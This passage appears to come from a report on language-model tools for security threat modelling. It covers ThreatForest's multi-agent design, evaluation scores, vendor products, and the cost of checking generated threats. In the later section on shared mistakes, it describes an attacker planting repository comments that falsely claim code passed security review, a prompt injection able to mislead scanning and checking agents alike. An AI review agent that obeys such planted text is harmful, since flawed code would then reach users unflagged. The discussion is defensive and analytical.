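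Even small models can recognise some attacks on AI. In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) gave a diagram of an AI agent to Llama 3.2 Vision, a model with 11 billion parameters. It flagged only prompt injection. After further training on labelled diagrams, it also flagged poisoned context and unsafe use of tools. In the full ASTRIDE system, several such models examine a diagram and a larger one merges their answers into a single threat model. Bandara and colleagues call the result accurate, but they give sample outputs and training curves rather than an accuracy figure.

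### From a code repository to a list of threats

Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *THREATFOREST*, describe a system that starts from a code repository, the store of a program's source code and settings. They all work for Amazon Web Services. ThreatForest divides the job among several AI agents:

1. A scanner agent reads the repository and summarises the system's services, logins, data flows and hosting.
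2. A person can correct this summary, and another agent asks them follow-up questions.
3. A threat agent writes a list of threats. Each one states who the attacker is, what access they have, what they do and what harm follows.
4. A person can remove threats, change their priority or point out missing ones.
5. For each threat, an agent draws an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below.
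6. A small language model matches each step to the most similar technique in MITRE ATT&CK, and an agent suggests defences.
7. A program estimates how likely an attacker is to reach each step, and the report puts the likeliest paths first.

Between these stages, ordinary code checks the agents' output and sends it back if, for example, a threat refers to a component that isn't in the summary. These checks can't catch a threat that is well formed but wrong.

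One of the sample applications is a chatbot that stores its conversations in a database. ThreatForest suggested that an insider with access to the database could copy personal data from the chat history. In the attack tree, the insider lists the tables, reads the history, extracts the personal data and exports it. Its proposed defence was to limit each part of the program to the tables it needs. The threat is sensible but conventional, and Leo and colleagues don't report how many of the chatbot's 12 threats were ML-specific.

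ThreatForest builds each tree separately, so it can't use what it finds about one threat when analysing another. If a stolen account allows both data theft and further break-ins, it appears in two trees. ThreatForest's report lists techniques that several trees share, but no agent looks for attacks that combine weaknesses from different trees. Such combinations are a large part of why machine-learning systems are hard to analyse.

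### How good is the result?

Leo and colleagues tested ThreatForest on seven sample applications, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025. A run took 9.2 minutes and cost $7.78 on average. At that price, the company with 200 systems could analyse all of them every quarter for about $6,200 a year.

Three AI raters scored the results from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant "acceptable" and 0.75 "good". Each had different instructions, such as to penalise anything that didn't fit the application. A fourth AI agent could then lower a score but not raise it. For comparison, Leo and colleagues had one agent using the same model produce everything in a single conversation.

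| | ThreatForest | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Quality of attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Share of ATT&CK matches the raters accepted | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Quality of defences | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The single agent scored higher than ThreatForest on everything except the attack trees, while ThreatForest produced nearly three times as many attack steps. The raters accepted few of ThreatForest's ATT&CK matches because the small model that did the matching often chose badly, whereas the single agent picked the techniques itself.

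None of these scores measures recall, because Leo and colleagues had no reference list of threats for the applications. ThreatForest found exactly 12 threats in every application, from a chatbot to a car factory's systems, which suggests that its instructions set the number. The scores also come from AI raters, and Leo and colleagues plan for human experts to review them but don't report the results.

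### Tests of other models

In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) gave eight models descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE types applied. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters. Four were general models from Meta's Llama 3 family, and the other four had extra training on telecommunications or cybersecurity.

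The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Pourhanifeh and colleagues lowered the score when a model gave unusable answers. When the models gave their single most probable answer, a general model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, did best. It found 11 of the 14 correct labels and added 7 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.69. The version with cybersecurity training reached 0.63 at best.

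Even an F1 of 0.69 is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that assigned all six STRIDE types to every threat would score 0.56. It would find all 14 correct labels and add 22 wrong ones. Only 3 of the 26 combinations of model and prompt scored higher than that. But these models are very small by current standards, and an analyst can find a threat without knowing which STRIDE type it belongs to.

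Grofsky (2025) tested AegisShield, a tool built on OpenAI's models, by comparing more than 8,000 threats it generated with 243 that experts had written for 15 case studies. The generated threats were easier to read than the experts' and similar in meaning, and the tool mapped 85.4% of its threats to ATT&CK techniques. But with about 33 generated threats for every expert one, some close matches are likely. A high mapping rate is also weak evidence of quality, because ThreatForest matched almost every attack step to a technique, but its raters accepted only 29% of the matches.

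No study from 2026 seems to have compared a current model with experts on a complete threat model. The closest is *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026), which compares a model's findings about attacks and defences in mobile networks with a list made by people. The model reported 125 items that weren't on the human list. Six of these were only recommendations that nobody had tested. The model collected findings from existing studies, which is easier than working out how someone could attack a new system.

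Most of these tests used models much weaker than today's. Auspex, the AI tool from 2025, ran on GPT-4, according to Bandara and colleagues. The results therefore probably understate what current models can do, but nobody has published figures showing by how much.

### What the AI laboratories offer

OpenAI launched its security agent, Codex Security, on March 6, 2026, two weeks after Anthropic introduced a competing product (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Codex Security* help page, the agent reads a repository and writes a threat model covering entry points for attackers, trust boundaries, sensitive data and important code. It then looks for flaws, tries to reproduce them in an isolated environment and proposes fixes for people to review.

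Anthropic's Claude Security works in a similar way. By late October 2026 it ran on the company's Claude Mythos model and could cover up to eight repositories in one project, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*. It also scans new code as developers add it, which could help a lot with systems that keep changing, because many companies create a threat model once and rarely return to it.

In these products, "threat model" has a narrower meaning than security teams usually give it. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* describes a short summary that guides the search for flaws, and its four-sentence example doesn't list threats or planned responses. The agents report flaws in code, whereas a full threat model also covers dangers in a design that the developers have implemented correctly. For example, the marketplace's weekly retraining on buyers' reports could work as intended and still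 let the phone seller poison the classifier.

Anthropic's examples of what Claude Security finds are all conventional vulnerabilities, such as SQL injection, missing access checks and weak encryption. They don't include prompt injection or data poisoning. These are only examples, and a customer can add its own concerns to the threat model, but somebody has to know about them first.

Anthropic also uses a model for work closer to what the experts usually do. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by its deputy head of security, Clinton, describes an application that reads a project's design document, identifies possible weaknesses and suggests defences. It can also look up company policies and past decisions. Clinton reports that it saved the application security team most of its time. If the model rates a project's risk as low enough, the project's team can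 now approve it without waiting for an expert.

Clinton doesn't report how many threats these design reviews miss, but he does report that Anthropic's automated code reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. This is a hard test, since all of those bugs had already got past the earlier checks. Even so, it shows that an automated review can miss a lot.

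### Who checks 300 threats?

The main objection to automation is that it moves the bottleneck from writing threats to checking them. If a model generates 300 threats for one system and an expert spends five minutes on each, checking them all would take 25 hours. In the 45-hour Toreon project, finding and ranking threats by hand took 16 hours. In an average project of 69 hours, the same share would be about 25 hours, so the company would save no time.

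A shorter list of threats doesn't necessarily solve the problem. At five minutes per item, an expert could check ThreatForest's 12 threats in an hour, but its 240 attack steps would take another 20 hours.

A model could also help people check threats. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, tried this in a pilot study with 41 master's students. Each student judged 20 threats to two software systems. Half of the threats were real, and the researchers made up the other half. Some students could ask GPT-3.5 for advice, some had a data flow diagram, some had both, and some had neither.

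| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgements (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and model | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with access to the language model accepted more real threats, but also more bogus ones. Those who had both kinds of help did little better than guessing. All the students who could use the model took its first answer, and most of them knew little about security.

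The groups had only about ten students each, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models. A better model would give better advice, but people might question it even less. Mbaka and Tuma planned to repeat the experiment with practitioners.

Checking appears to be a bottleneck outside the laboratory too. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of 97 (6%) that had been fixed, according to its guide as reposted in traeai's *使用大语言模型保障源代码安全*. Anthropic concludes that finding flaws is now the easy part, and that checking, ranking and fixing them takes longer.

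Shostack + Friends draws a different lesson from the 97 fixes, which is that models able to write software should also be able to write fixes that work. The same post quotes Anthropic's figure that users patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7 in three weeks. The contrast suggests that the delay depends partly on who has to fix the code. A company can assign staff to fix its own code, while many open-source projects rely on volunteers.

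SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* warns that teams flooded with automated reports start trying to cut the noise instead of the risk. Tenable, another security company, found that a frontier model made one senior researcher as productive as five, but the company still considers the expert who writes the threat model and judges the findings to be the scarce resource. Both companies sell security expertise, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

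### Letting models do the checking

Models could check threats as well as write them. OpenAI's launch post, *Codex Security*, reports that the rate of false positives fell by more than half during testing, but doesn't give the rate. At Anthropic, review agents have to write a proof that each finding is valid. Clinton says that as confidence in the findings grew, the share of code changes that received substantial comments rose from 16% to 54%.

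Using a second model as a filter could save a lot of time. Suppose 90 of the 300 threats are real, and the filter discards 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the real ones. The expert would then have 123 threats to check, which would take about 10 hours instead of 25.

But the filter would also have thrown away nine real threats. The expert could check a random sample of 20 of the 177 discarded threats in less than two hours. That sample would still have about a one in three chance of missing all nine, and the filter would then appear to have discarded no real threats.

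Running an attack gives better evidence of a flaw than asking another model. If Codex Security breaks into a test copy of the system, the flaw is real. A failed attempt proves much less, especially for ML-specific threats. If a prompt injection works 10% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five attempts will all fail. To test the phone seller's attack, the agent would have to submit false reports, retrain the classifier and see which listings it hides. And if a team does its threat modelling at the design stage, there may be nothing to attack yet.

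### When the checker makes the same mistake

A filter can remove wrong threats, but it can't add threats that the first model missed. A second model could write its own list instead. If each model independently misses 20% of the threats, both will miss only 4%. If they always miss the same threats, the figure stays at 20%.

The real figure is probably in between, because models are trained on much of the same text. If little of that text covers a particular attack, several models may miss it. They may also make the same mistake about a common defence.

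Leo and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own study. The single agent's ATT&CK matches scored well, but the raters that approved them ran on the same family of models as the agent. The researchers then had a model from another family score a small sample, and it agreed with the raters on 12 of 14 matches. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one family explains the good scores, but both families could still miss the same errors.

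Clinton says Anthropic's review agents don't share biases and blind spots because each has a narrow task and works separately. Working separately should stop one agent's mistake from influencing the next. It may do less to prevent shared blind spots if the agents run on the same model, because separate instructions don't give a model new knowledge.

An attacker might even cause a shared mistake deliberately. A security agent reads everything in a repository, including comments that outsiders may have written. A comment claiming that dangerous code had already passed a security review might mislead both the agent that looks for flaws and the agent that checks its work. Even a tool that looks for prompt injection can be manipulated by it. Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* explains that its scanner treats such text as data, not instructions, but warns that this is no defence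 against a hostile repository.

People therefore need a way to catch errors that doesn't depend on the models' assessments. Anthropic's staff review a sample of automated approvals, with more weight on risky ones. They also try to slip malicious changes past new review agents. These tests are valuable because they show whether the agents catch attacks the staff can think of, but they won't reveal an attack nobody there knows about.

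Another test is whether a tool can find flaws that are already known. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) proposes running the agent on a company's own code as it was just before each past vulnerability was fixed, to see whether it finds the flaw. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* uses two applications that their developers made insecure on purpose. It gives the threat-modelling tools only the architecture, diagrams and descriptions, which is closer to what a team has at the design stage.

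Neither method relies entirely on lists written by experts, who also miss threats. But few companies have records of data poisoning or membership inference attacks on their own systems, so an agent could score well on past flaws and still miss most ML-specific threats.

### What the code doesn't show

Code has one big advantage over architecture documents, which are often missing or out of date. The marketplace's code would show that the retraining program reads the table of buyers' reports, even if no diagram showed it. An agent that drafted the diagram from the code could also save experts some of the hours they spend drawing it.

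Much of what matters to an attacker isn't in the code, though. The e-mail company's repository wouldn't show how its model provider chose the training data or who could alter it. It might not show that two customers are direct competitors, which makes a leak between their reports much more serious. It also might not show that an employee reads every report before it goes out, or that this employee left last month.

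Anthropic warns that Claude Security can miss how a company has deployed its software, and asks customers to correct the threat model. Yan (2026), a member of Anthropic's technical staff, likewise argues in the talk *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code* that a security agent needs to know about the wider system.

Connecting the model to internal documents helps only if those documents are accurate. Google Cloud warns that a model might find an old architecture diagram and describe a safe route that no longer exists. Even an up-to-date data flow diagram leaves a lot out. Sion, Yskout and colleagues point out in *Security Threat Modeling* that these diagrams are deliberately simple and have significant drawbacks as the main input for threat modelling.

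An agent can also ask people for knowledge that nobody has written down, as ThreatForest's interviewer does, but some of their answers will be wrong. For example, if a data scientist says that internal data is safe without having checked, the agent might drop a real threat unless it asks how they know.

### What people learn from doing it together

Besides producing a threat model, threat modelling meetings help a team agree on how the system works and which risks matter. A developer who hears why a customer's PDF is dangerous may remember it when designing the next feature. They are less likely to learn this from a report that lists 300 threats.

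Meetings take up a lot of the experts' time. A company could keep them but have a language model draft the diagram and a first list of threats beforehand, leaving the meeting for information that wasn't available to the model. People may find it harder to think of other threats once they have seen a convincing list, so the team could write down its own ideas before reading the model's. The company could also use those ideas to check the model's list without relying on another model.

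Using language models could also reduce the supply of experts. Some junior staff already get little practice because senior people usually do the work. If models take over threat modelling for routine systems, beginners may get even less practice, and fewer will learn to judge whether the threats a model lists are real.
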